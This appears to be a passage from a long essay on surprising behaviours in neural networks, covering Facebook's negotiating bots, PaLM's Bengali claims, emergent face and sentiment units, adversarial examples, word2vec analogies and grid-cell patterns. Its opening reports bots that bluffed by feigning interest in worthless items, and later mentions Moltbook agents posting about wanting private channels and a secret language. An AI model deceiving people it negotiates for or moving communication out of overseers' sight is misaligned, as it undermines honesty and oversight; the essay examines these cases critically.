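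Their evidence is also thinner than the phrase "learnt to deceive" suggests. They mention "numerous cases" but give no count, and they do not report how often the imitating bot asked for worthless items. People who bargain often open with more than they want, so the bot may have copied the habit from them. The researchers say that the people in their data were generally honest, which counts against this, but a comparison between the two bots would have been better evidence. It is unclear whether they expected the behaviour. They explain elsewhere in the paper that planning by score makes deceptive messages more likely, but they may have written that after seeing the results.

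The bot also annoyed human players by beginning messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that messages with these openings usually came at the end of the human dialogues, so the simulated partner rarely kept arguing after receiving one, but real people did. The bot that combined reinforcement training with planning reached a deal in only 57 per cent of its negotiations with humans, against 77 per cent for the imitating bot. It averaged 4.6 points to its human partners' 4.2, but the imitating bot averaged 4.7.

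The news agency AFP covered the bluffing on the day of Facebook's post, in *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), but the secret language dominated the headlines in July. The bluffing arguably deserved more attention, because the researchers had already trained the language drift away, while the finished bot still bluffed when it negotiated with people.

### The program that taught itself Bengali

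In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* visited Google. According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley told viewers that one program had "adapted, on its own" to prompts in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, then said that with very little prompting the program could "translate all of Bengali".

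The program was PaLM, the language model in whose training data Briakou, Cherry and Foster later found millions of accidental translations. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of the training data, according to Google's own paper. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so even this small share comes to about 200 million tokens of Bengali.

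A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. This is fair, because Pelley made the false claim. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked PaLM in Bengali for the national song of Bangladesh during a conference demonstration a year earlier. Pichai (2022) called the correct answer "not that surprising", since one would expect such content to exist in Bengali.

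But he also said that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", which was wrong. Briakou and colleagues found translated sentence pairs for 44 languages, including Bengali, in the training data, and concluded that none of the 44 is "truly zero-shot". They published a year after the speech, so Pichai may well have believed what he said.

The remaining result is real but smaller. With no examples in the prompt, PaLM averaged 30.9 BLEU when translating into English from 29 languages with little training text, including Bengali. It is unknown how much the accidental translations contributed to its performance in Bengali, because the experiment that removed them reported the effect for languages with far more training text. The linguist Emily Bender asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

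### Intentions added, explanations left out

In all three stories, a system did something that its builders had not specified, and the person telling the story attributed an intention to it. In these accounts, software "determined" the best method, bots defied their code, and a program adapted "on its own". Each account left out the ordinary explanation, which the builders had published. The Google stories omitted that translating through English worked better. Reports on Facebook's bots blamed disobedience rather than the lack of a reward for using English, and CBS did not mention the Bengali text. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes Bender's remark that a system's performance is bound to be surprising "if you create ignorance about the training data".

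The companies share the blame. Facebook wrote that its agents had developed their own language, and Google's spokesperson, even while correcting CBS, said that PaLM had learned its abilities "on its own". Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, complained to The Register in 2017 that the large laboratories publish articles that have "the look and feel of journalism" but make little effort to be objective.

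The Facebook story resurfaced in early 2026, when AI agents on a social network called Moltbook posted about wanting private channels and a secret language. Batra told Kahn that it was like watching the "same movie" again. Kahn explains that the cause was almost certainly different. The Facebook bots drifted while they were still being trained, whereas the Moltbook agents were language models whose parameters no longer changed. They were probably writing the kind of posts that their training text made likely on a forum for bots, and Batra noted that this text would have included the coverage of his own experiment. But Kahn thinks real drift could return if developers train agents together by reinforcement learning, as Facebook did.

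## What did networks learn to detect without being told to?

In some networks of the 2010s, researchers found single units whose activations tracked a familiar concept, such as a face, a bed or the sentiment of a review, even though the training data had no labels for these concepts. The match with familiar concepts made these units much easier to interpret than the vectors behind the "secret language" stories.

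### How a unit comes to follow something unlabelled

Gradient descent tends to make units sensitive to properties of the input that help the network reach its objective, even if no label marks those properties. The counting unit in the invented lamp network is an example.

To find such units, researchers run thousands of inputs through the trained network and record every unit's activation. They can look at the inputs that activate one unit most and try to work out what these have in common. They can also start with a concept, collect labelled examples of it, and measure how well each unit separates those examples from everything else. They use the labels only for testing, since the network's weights no longer change.

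In a network with thousands of units, some unit will probably correlate with almost any concept a researcher picks, so researchers should run the same search in an untrained network as a control.

### Faces and cats in YouTube frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures. They trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. Other large networks at the time had around 10 million parameters.

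The network was an autoencoder, which encodes its input and then tries to reproduce the input from the encoding. The picture itself serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The loss had two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × Σ √(ε + sum of squared activations in a pool)

A pool is a small group of neighbouring units, the sum Σ runs over all pools, ε is a tiny constant, and λ sets how much the second part counts. Nothing in the loss refers to faces. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1. If they are in the same pool, they add √2, or about 1.41, to the sum. If they are in different pools, they add 2. Training therefore favours weights that put units that are often active together in the same pool. The pool's combined output then changes little when a pattern shifts or deforms slightly. The researchers stacked three such stages so that later units could respond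 to larger and more varied patterns.

The researchers then tested every unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from other images.

| Method | Correct on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the untrained network | 67.0% |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
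| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best unit after normal training | 81.7% |

The best unit made about half as many errors as a program that always answers "no face". This accuracy is somewhat inflated, because Le and colleagues chose both the unit and the threshold on the same images they used to measure it. But they searched the untrained network in the same way and got only 67.0 per cent, so the selection cannot explain most of the result. For the row on training without faces, they removed every training frame in which an ordinary face-detection program found a face, and the best unit then did no better than a simple template.

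Nobody told the network to detect faces, but Le and colleagues were looking for a unit that did. Neuroscientists had reported cells in the human brain, informally called "grandmother neurons", that seemed to respond to one particular person, and the team wanted to know whether something similar could arise in a network trained without labels. They described their success as contrary to "what appears to be a widely-held intuition". They named nobody who held this intuition, but they noted that most earlier methods for unlabelled data had found only simple features such as edges and blobs, which makes it plausible that many people did.

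After finding the face unit, the researchers also searched deliberately for units that detected cats and human bodies, because both are common on YouTube. The best cat unit scored about 75 per cent and the best body unit about 77 per cent, compared with the same 64.8 per cent for always answering "no".

### Objects in a network trained on scenes

Training on labels can also teach a network to detect things the labels do not name. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network that learned to detect objects, although its labels named only scenes. It was trained on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled with one of 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery".

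For each unit, the researchers collected the 60 images that activated it most. To find out which part of an image mattered, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a small patch covered in a different place, and recorded how much the activation changed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then looked at the important regions, named their common theme and marked any that did not fit. The researchers kept units for which more than 75 per cent of the images fitted the theme.

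In the last layer before the network combined information from the whole image, 141 of the 256 units seemed to detect objects. They included 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for different kinds of lamp. Zhou and colleagues found this surprising, particularly because a network of the same design trained to name objects had fewer object detectors.

The analysis in "Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" makes the object detectors less surprising. When the researchers removed as much as possible from bedroom pictures without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87 per cent of cases. They also counted how many kinds of scene each object was most useful for recognising. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object, compared with 0.54 for how often the object appeared. Someone who knew the scene labels could probably have predicted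 many of the detectors, although there is no sign that anyone tried.

"Detector" may not be the right word for such units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in a similar network trained to name objects. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so it easily passed the 75 per cent rule. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the test set did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was low enough to include most of the butterflies, about 99 per cent of the images above it showed something else.

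That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because fewer than two in every thousand test images were monarch butterflies, so even a good detector would produce many false alarms for each hit. Still, a unit's top 60 images reveal little about how it responds to the rest. Gale and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to an unknown feature more common in monarch butterflies than in other things.

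### Quotation marks and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for similar units in networks that predict text one character at a time. They trained some on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux operating system.

These networks were recurrent, which means that they read text in order and carry a fixed set of numbers from one character to the next. They cannot go back to earlier text, so they must carry forward anything they will need later. The type of network that Karpathy and colleagues examined most closely, called an LSTM, stores some of these numbers in memory cells. At each character, a cell's value c becomes

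new c = f × old c + i × g

where the network computes f, i and g from the current character and its own state. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value. To track quotations, a cell could add 1 at an opening quotation mark, hold that value through the quoted text, and reset to 0 at the closing mark by setting f to 0. This would help the network predict the closing mark.

Karpathy and colleagues found a cell in the *War and Peace* network that behaved similarly. Another cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character, which helps predict when the line will end. In the network trained on code, some cells tracked comments, the brackets after "if", or indentation depth.

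Karpathy and colleagues note that it is easy to choose weights by hand that make a cell track quotations. People could reasonably doubt, though, that training would find such weights. To save computation, the researchers calculated the effect of each weight over only 100 characters at a time, so the calculation could not directly capture any longer connection. Yet the quotation cell kept its value over a passage of about 230 characters. The researchers suggest that the cell first learned from short quotations and then generalised to long ones.

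They presented the cells as selected examples and did not change a cell's value to see whether the predictions changed. However, there is indirect evidence that the networks used such information. Their best network predicted text better than a statistical model that used only the previous 20 characters, and its advantage was large on characters that depend on more distant text.

Cells that track punctuation are very different from cells that track meaning. A year later, *LSTMVis* (2016), which introduced a tool for inspecting these networks, called it "unclear" whether they naturally discovered phrases, grammar or topics. The paper was written before the next result, so it is useful evidence of what people believed at the time.

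### A unit for sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it for a month to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a review was positive or negative from the network's final state after reading it. The training used labelled reviews and a penalty that pushed the classifier to use as few units as possible. It used surprisingly few. On a standard set of film reviews from the website IMDB, a threshold on just one unit classified 92.30 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that could use all 4,096 units.

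The training objective did not include sentiment, but tracking sentiment helps a network predict the text of reviews. Suppose a review begins "The zip broke on the second day and I am very" and the next word is "disappointed", so the network has to predict a "d". Across all reviews, "very" might be followed by "happy" far more often, so a network that retained no information about the broken zip might give "d" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. A network that had stored the reviewer's mood might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. These numbers are invented, but similar predictions come up throughout a review, and one stored number for sentiment can help with all of them.

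Radford and colleagues call it an open question why so much of this information ended up in one unit. They suggest that the design of the memory cells may encourage this, since the network updates each cell with its own values of f and i.

They also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" with the unit at 1 and "A waste of time and money" with it at −1, although some of the −1 reviews still contained positive sentences. The network therefore used the unit to generate text, which nobody had shown for the face unit or the quotation cell.

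In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI said it was "very surprised" that its model had learned an interpretable feature and discovered the concept of sentiment. The paper shows that Radford and colleagues had set out to learn a representation that captured sentiment, and chose Amazon reviews for that reason, but they apparently had not expected to find most of the information about sentiment in a single unit.

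The network's performance depended heavily on the choice of data. It set a new record on short film reviews, but on a large set of reviews of local businesses it scored slightly below a simple classifier based on common words and phrases. It did poorly at judging how similar two picture captions were in meaning. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to encode the exact sentiment of a review. Radford's later work on GPT-2 used a much broader collection of web text.

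Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the classification depended on the sentiment unit. When they trained a classifier on all the other units, its accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent. On a set of short film reviews, most random selections of 100 units did better than the sentiment unit alone. When they trained the network again, a similar unit appeared, but with positive and negative reversed.

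These results show that the other units also carried a lot of information about sentiment, but not that the network could have done without the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest hid the unit only from the classifier. It was still active while the network read the review, so the other units may have received some of their information from it.

Their test of the full set of units is stronger evidence against the idea that the network had understood a reviewer's opinion. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, accuracy fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, about the same as guessing. The final state mostly reflected the tone of the most recent text. One added word affected longer reviews less, but ten added words had the same effect.

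### Patterns people cannot see

Detectors for faces, beds and sentiment were easy to recognise because people already have words for those things. Networks also use patterns that people do not notice, and the first sign of this was a failure.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer:

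minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = the wrong label

Here x is the picture, r is the change to its pixels and f is the network's answer. The researchers found changes that people could hardly see but that made a well-known image network label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They also produced them for the network in which Le and colleagues had found the face unit. They trained a classifier on that network's features to recognise cars, and it missed cars in altered pictures that looked unchanged to a person.

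This is one of the best-supported cases of an unexpected result, because the researchers described the common assumption it contradicted, that a network which generalises well would give the same answer to two nearly identical pictures. Networks still recognised about half of the handwritten digits after the researchers had added so much random noise that people could hardly read them. Much smaller changes, designed for a particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

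Some of the adversarial examples also fooled other networks, although the researchers had assumed that the changes would exploit accidents of one training run. With two networks of different sizes trained on the digits, 7 per cent of the examples made for one fooled the other, and 20 per cent did in the reverse direction. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Some adversarial examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures.

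In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples work mainly because many small changes add up. Suppose a unit adds up 40,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and someone raises or lowers every pixel by 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by 40,000 × 0.0001 = 4. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.02. Tiny changes can therefore have a large effect, but only if someone chooses them to match the weights.

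This explains how small changes can matter, but not what the weights respond to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes alter real patterns in the data. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a pattern f useful if y × f(x) is positive on average over pictures x, so that it helps to predict the label. The pattern is also robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst small change to each picture. A pattern can be useful but not robust, and ordinary training does not penalise a network for using it.

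To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They might take a picture of a dog, alter it very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

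| Training data | Correct on normal test pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The last row is the most striking because, if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what people see should call normal dogs cats and score below chance. It can reach 43.7 per cent only if the invisible changes contained patterns that also occur in real cats. This helps explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn some of the same patterns.

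The experiment shows that such patterns exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and mention another researcher's adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

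*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. A network could rely heavily on such a detail because it predicts the label well, and a small change to the image could then disrupt that detail.

### How much a single unit can explain

Szegedy and colleagues had also questioned the search for meaningful units. They compared the pictures that most activated a single unit with those that scored highest on a random weighted mixture of units. The pictures in each set seemed to share a theme. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units, much as it does in word vectors. The result could also mean that people are good at finding themes in any small set of similar pictures, which would be a reason to distrust the method.

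Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to a network than other units. They measured this selectivity as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ₂ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then fixed each unit's activation at zero, one at a time, and measured how much worse the network became.

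Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The correlation between the two was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small photographs, where the more selective units tended to matter less. The researchers cited the face, object and sentiment units that others had emphasised, and suggested that networks may not need such units to perform well.

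They measured a unit's importance by performance over all classes, which can hide a large effect on one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 points on youth hostels. A 15-point loss on one class in 365 lowers the average by 0.04 points. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger loss on the class most affected, so the two studies are compatible.

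No single unit held everything the network had learned about a type of scene. Removing the five most important units for that type lowered accuracy on it by about 28 per cent on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent.

Removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need selective units, and in some cases these units made performance worse. The paper warns that selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks work. This fits the results for sentiment. The training objective rewards a network for having useful information, but usually does not reward it for keeping that information in one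 unit.

Later research has therefore looked more at directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that one direction captured most of the difference between positive and negative text in a range of newer language models, and confirmed with causal interventions that the models used it. Researchers still find single units with a clear meaning. Fortune reported in 2021 that OpenAI had found units in a large image network that were each associated with one concept.

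Directions can also explain why many units respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A network may represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally far apart. If only one feature is present at a time, the two activations together identify it. The first unit alone cannot distinguish the second feature from the third, because its activation is −0.5 for both. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can have other causes, and may occur even when a network has enough units for all its features.

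To recover features like these, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found that features recovered this way scored higher than single units in language models on a measure of how easy they were to interpret. But the quality of such a set of features is hard to judge. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, notes that researchers rely on rough indicators, such as how accurately the features reproduce the original activations, and on slow inspection by hand.

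## Why did word analogies and grid-cell patterns appear inside networks?

Researchers found meaningful directions in networks long before they used sparse autoencoders to extract them. In 2013 they reported that the step from "man" to "woman" in a network's word vectors was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so vector addition could solve analogies. In 2018, networks trained to track position developed units resembling grid cells, which are brain cells involved in navigation. The designers had not specified either structure. Later studies attributed the analogies mostly to patterns in the text and the grid patterns largely to the designers' choices.

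### A vector for every word

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) first reported the analogies in a recurrent language model. Mikolov and others at Google then built simpler networks that trained much faster, and released the code as word2vec. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues trained one of these networks, the skip-gram model, to predict the words up to ten places before and after each word in a text.

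*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) added a method called negative sampling, which replaces this prediction with an easier task. The network has to tell pairs of words that really occurred near each other from pairs put together at random. Each word has one vector, w, for when it is the central word and another, c, for when it is a neighbour. The network's estimate that a pair is real is

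P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c))

where w · c is the dot product: multiply the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and add up the results. The loss is −log P for a real pair and −log(1 − P) for a random one. If the dot product is 2, P is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if the pair is real but 2.13 if it is random.

Gradient descent raises the dot products of words that often occur together and lowers the others. "Coffee" and "tea" end up with similar vectors because both must have high dot products with neighbours such as "cup". The objective deals with one pair of words at a time and contains no term for analogies.

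### King minus man plus woman

Five invented vectors show how the arithmetic works.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (0, 5, 0) |
| woman | (0, 5, 3) |
| king | (6, 4, 0) |
| queen | (6, 4, 3) |
| castle | (7, 0, 0) |

Here the first number is high for royal things, the second for people and the third for women. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and usually none of them has such a clear meaning. The loss depends only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together would not change it.

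King minus man plus woman is (6 − 0 + 0, 4 − 5 + 5, 0 − 0 + 3), or (6, 4, 3), which is the vector for "queen". With real vectors, the result never exactly matches a word's vector, so the program picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, leaving out the three words in the question.

Mikolov and colleagues tested their language model on 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" The largest vectors scored 39.6 per cent. An older method without a neural network scored at most 16.5 per cent, and guessing would score a small fraction of one per cent. The Google group wrote a larger test, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. The group's best skip-gram vectors, trained on six billion words of news, scored 65.6 per cent overall, even though the test counted synonyms as mistakes.

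The Google paper also included a table of analogies completed with word vectors. The pair Einstein and scientist correctly gave "painter" for Picasso. The pair copper and Cu gave "Au" for gold but "plutonium" for uranium. The pair Japan and sushi gave "bratwurst" for Germany and "tapas" for France.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig called their results surprising by-products of training on plain text, since the model had no knowledge of grammar or meaning. By the time of the Google paper, the builders said they had designed the new networks to make the vector arithmetic more accurate. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, point out that cognitive scientists had already proposed a model of analogies as parallelograms, the shape that man, woman, queen and king form in the table above. People were surprised that training on neighbouring words produced this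 shape.

### How much the test gives away

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that excluding the words in the question from the possible answers makes a large difference, even though no sensible person would answer "king". When he allowed those words, the word nearest to the result of the sum was the one in the position of "king" in king − man + woman in 93 per cent of questions, and the one in the position of "woman" in another 5 per cent.

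A small change to the invented vectors shows how this can happen. If "woman" is (0, 5, 1), the step from man to woman is only a third as long as the step from king to queen. The sum is now (6, 4, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "king" and 0.97 with "queen". But the test excludes "king", so the program answers "queen" and is marked correct.

In this example the program doesn't need the step, because "queen" is already the nearest word to "king", at 0.92, ahead of "castle" at 0.83. Even a step in the wrong direction, king + man − woman, ends up closer to "queen" (0.86) than to "castle" (0.82).

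Linzen ran the same controls on real vectors. The usual method averaged 60 per cent accuracy over 14 kinds of question. Picking the nearest neighbour of the third word and ignoring the other two scored about 24 per cent, and picking the word most similar to both "king" and "woman" while ignoring "man" scored about 31 per cent. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70 per cent of the time, and moving in the opposite direction still scored 45 per cent.

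Reversing the questions lowered accuracy on well-known capitals from 90 to 53 per cent. It should have made no difference if the steps were consistent, because the step from Greece to Athens is the step from Athens to Greece taken backwards. Accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69 to 17 per cent, but that drop is easier to explain because a state has many cities.

About half of the reported accuracy therefore comes from nearness of one kind or another, but the rest is much too large to be chance. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the vectors do encode regularities, but that the steps are not similar enough to support the arithmetic the test requires. Consistent with this, the original Google paper reported that averaging the steps from ten word pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Averaging should help if each step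 combines a shared direction with a lot of noise.

### The counts behind the vectors

The network could have created the remaining regularity or copied it from the text. To find out, Levy and Goldberg built word vectors without a network in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (2014). Each vector had one number for every possible neighbouring word in each of four positions, and each number measured how much more often the two words occurred together than chance would predict. They compared these vectors with word2vec's on the Google questions.

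| Way of combining similarities | word2vec | Vectors made from counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting | 62.70% | 45.05% |
| Multiplying and dividing | 66.72% | 68.24% |

The two rows need some explanation. If every vector has length 1, finding the word nearest to king − man + woman is the same as finding the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

In a sum like this, one large similarity can outweigh the others. For the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", both kinds of vector gave "Mosul", another Iraqi city, because its strong similarity to Baghdad outweighed Iraq's greater similarity to England. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied the two similarities that should be high and divided by the one that should be low, which gave the right answer, "Iraq".

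With this formula, plain counts did slightly better than the network. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the network was "not discovering novel patterns" but preserving those in the counts. But the network had also fitted the patterns into 600 numbers per word and, as the top row of the table shows, made them much easier to retrieve by addition, which is what made it famous.

A proof explains why the network's vectors reflect the counts. In Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, the argument starts from a balance between real and random pairs. Suppose a text yields a million word pairs. "Queen" appears in 1,000 of them, "throne" in 500, and the two appear together in 50. If words fell at random, they would appear together 0.5 times. Suppose also that training uses five random pairs for every real one. The network will then meet "queen" and "throne" 50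 times as a real pair and about 2.5 times as a random one. The loss for this pair is lowest when the odds that the network gives to "real" match this ratio of 20 to 1, and that happens when the dot product is log 20, or about 3.0. In general, the best value is

w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))] − log k

where k is the number of random pairs per real pair. The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, a measure of association that linguists had used since 1990. The builders of word2vec had not mentioned PMI in their objective, but training pushes the vectors towards it.

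The formula holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to fit every pair, and a few hundred numbers per vector are far too few for a vocabulary of 189,533 words. The vectors must therefore compress the table of counts, and the proof does not establish which compressed version training will produce.

### Calculating the vectors without training a network

A more recent result fills this gap for a close approximation of word2vec. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the loss with a simpler formula that behaves almost identically when the dot products are small, and gave each word a single vector instead of two. They proved that training then amounts to compressing a table with the entries

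M = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

for every pair of words i and j. For "queen" and "throne" in the example, this is 49.5 divided by 25.25, or 1.96. For two words that never occur together it is −2, whereas PMI is minus infinity. This difference matters because a direct compression of PMI uses up most of its limited capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur.

Standard linear algebra can find the best compression of M without gradient descent. The researchers did this for the 10,000 words in their vocabulary, using two billion words of Wikipedia, and compared the results on the Google questions.

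| How the researchers obtained the vectors | Correct analogies |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training on the simplified loss | 65.1% |
| Direct compression of M | 66.3% |
| Direct compression of PMI, with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% |
| Direct compression of PMI | 8.4% |

In the theory, training also adds directions to the vectors one at a time, strongest first. A direction twice as strong takes roughly half as long to appear. When the training text was Wikipedia, the three strongest directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. A few strong directions account for most of the difference between the vectors for words such as "going" and "went", and the weaker directions added later contribute mainly noise.

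With this theory, someone in 2013 could have calculated the vectors from word counts in about ten minutes on one graphics card and tested them for analogies before training anything. But Karkada and colleagues assume nothing about language, so their theory alone does not predict that English text contains analogies.

### Why the text contains analogies

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for word analogies. They assume that a word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not royal and male or female, and that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the rest. For example, if being female made "her" four times as likely to appear nearby, "her" would be four times as likely near "queen" as near "king", and four times as likely near "woman" as near "man".

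Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Changing a word from male to female now adds log 4, or 1.39, to its association with "her", and a fixed amount to its association with each other neighbour. The step from king to queen is therefore the same as from man to woman. In the idealised model, the two steps match exactly when the vectors come from the logarithm of the counts. Without the logarithm, they match only approximately, and the match breaks down as the vectors get longer.

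This account explains an otherwise puzzling experiment. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested whether vectors encode capital cities because the text contains sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". They changed the training text, as Briakou and colleagues later did when they removed translations from PaLM's data. For each relation, Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence that contained any two words from that relation's list, then added other sentences containing the words separately to keep each word about as frequent as before.

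Most of the ability remained without the direct statements. Average accuracy on the meaning questions in the Google test fell from 51.9 to 42.7 per cent, and on a harder set of 20 relations it fell from 18.3 to 16.0 per cent. The direct statements do help, and the loss was larger for some relations, such as the capitals of the world, where accuracy fell from 49.4 to 33.6 per cent.

In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, an analogy involving "king" and "queen" should survive the deletion of every sentence that contains both words. Ten attributes with two values each allow 1,024 different words, and the deletion changes only one of the 1,024 associations that define "king". The other 1,023 still differ from those of "queen" in the usual way. The model is too simple, since a word such as "bank" has several meanings and real attributes are not independent. But when the researchers made the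 same kind of deletion in Wikipedia's counts, they found very little loss of accuracy.

### Grid cells in animals and in networks

When a rat walks around an open floor, a grid cell in its entorhinal cortex fires only at certain places, which form the corners of equilateral triangles that cover the floor. Each place has six nearest neighbours, so researchers describe the pattern as hexagonal. The pattern is striking because nothing on the floor marks these places.

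In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to track the position of a simulated animal, a task known as path integration or dead reckoning. At each step the network received only the animal's speed and direction, and it had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. The loss was the squared error in the position plus penalties for large weights and for high activity, which stood for the energy a brain uses. The researchers also added noise to every unit.

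Some units became active at several regularly spaced places. Others responded to a wall of the arena or to parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable patterns with no regular shape. The units that responded to walls appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones, and young rats develop the corresponding cells in the same order.

The network's lattice depended on the shape of the arena. It was usually rectangular in a square arena, whereas rats typically have triangular lattices even in square enclosures. The network came closer to the animal pattern only in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Its patterns also repeated only a few times across the arena, far less often than real ones.

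Cueva and Wei call the result surprising because the input contained nothing periodic. They did not specify grid-like units, but they had set out to check whether the network's units would resemble those of the entorhinal cortex, and they had used knowledge of the brain's navigation system to design the training.

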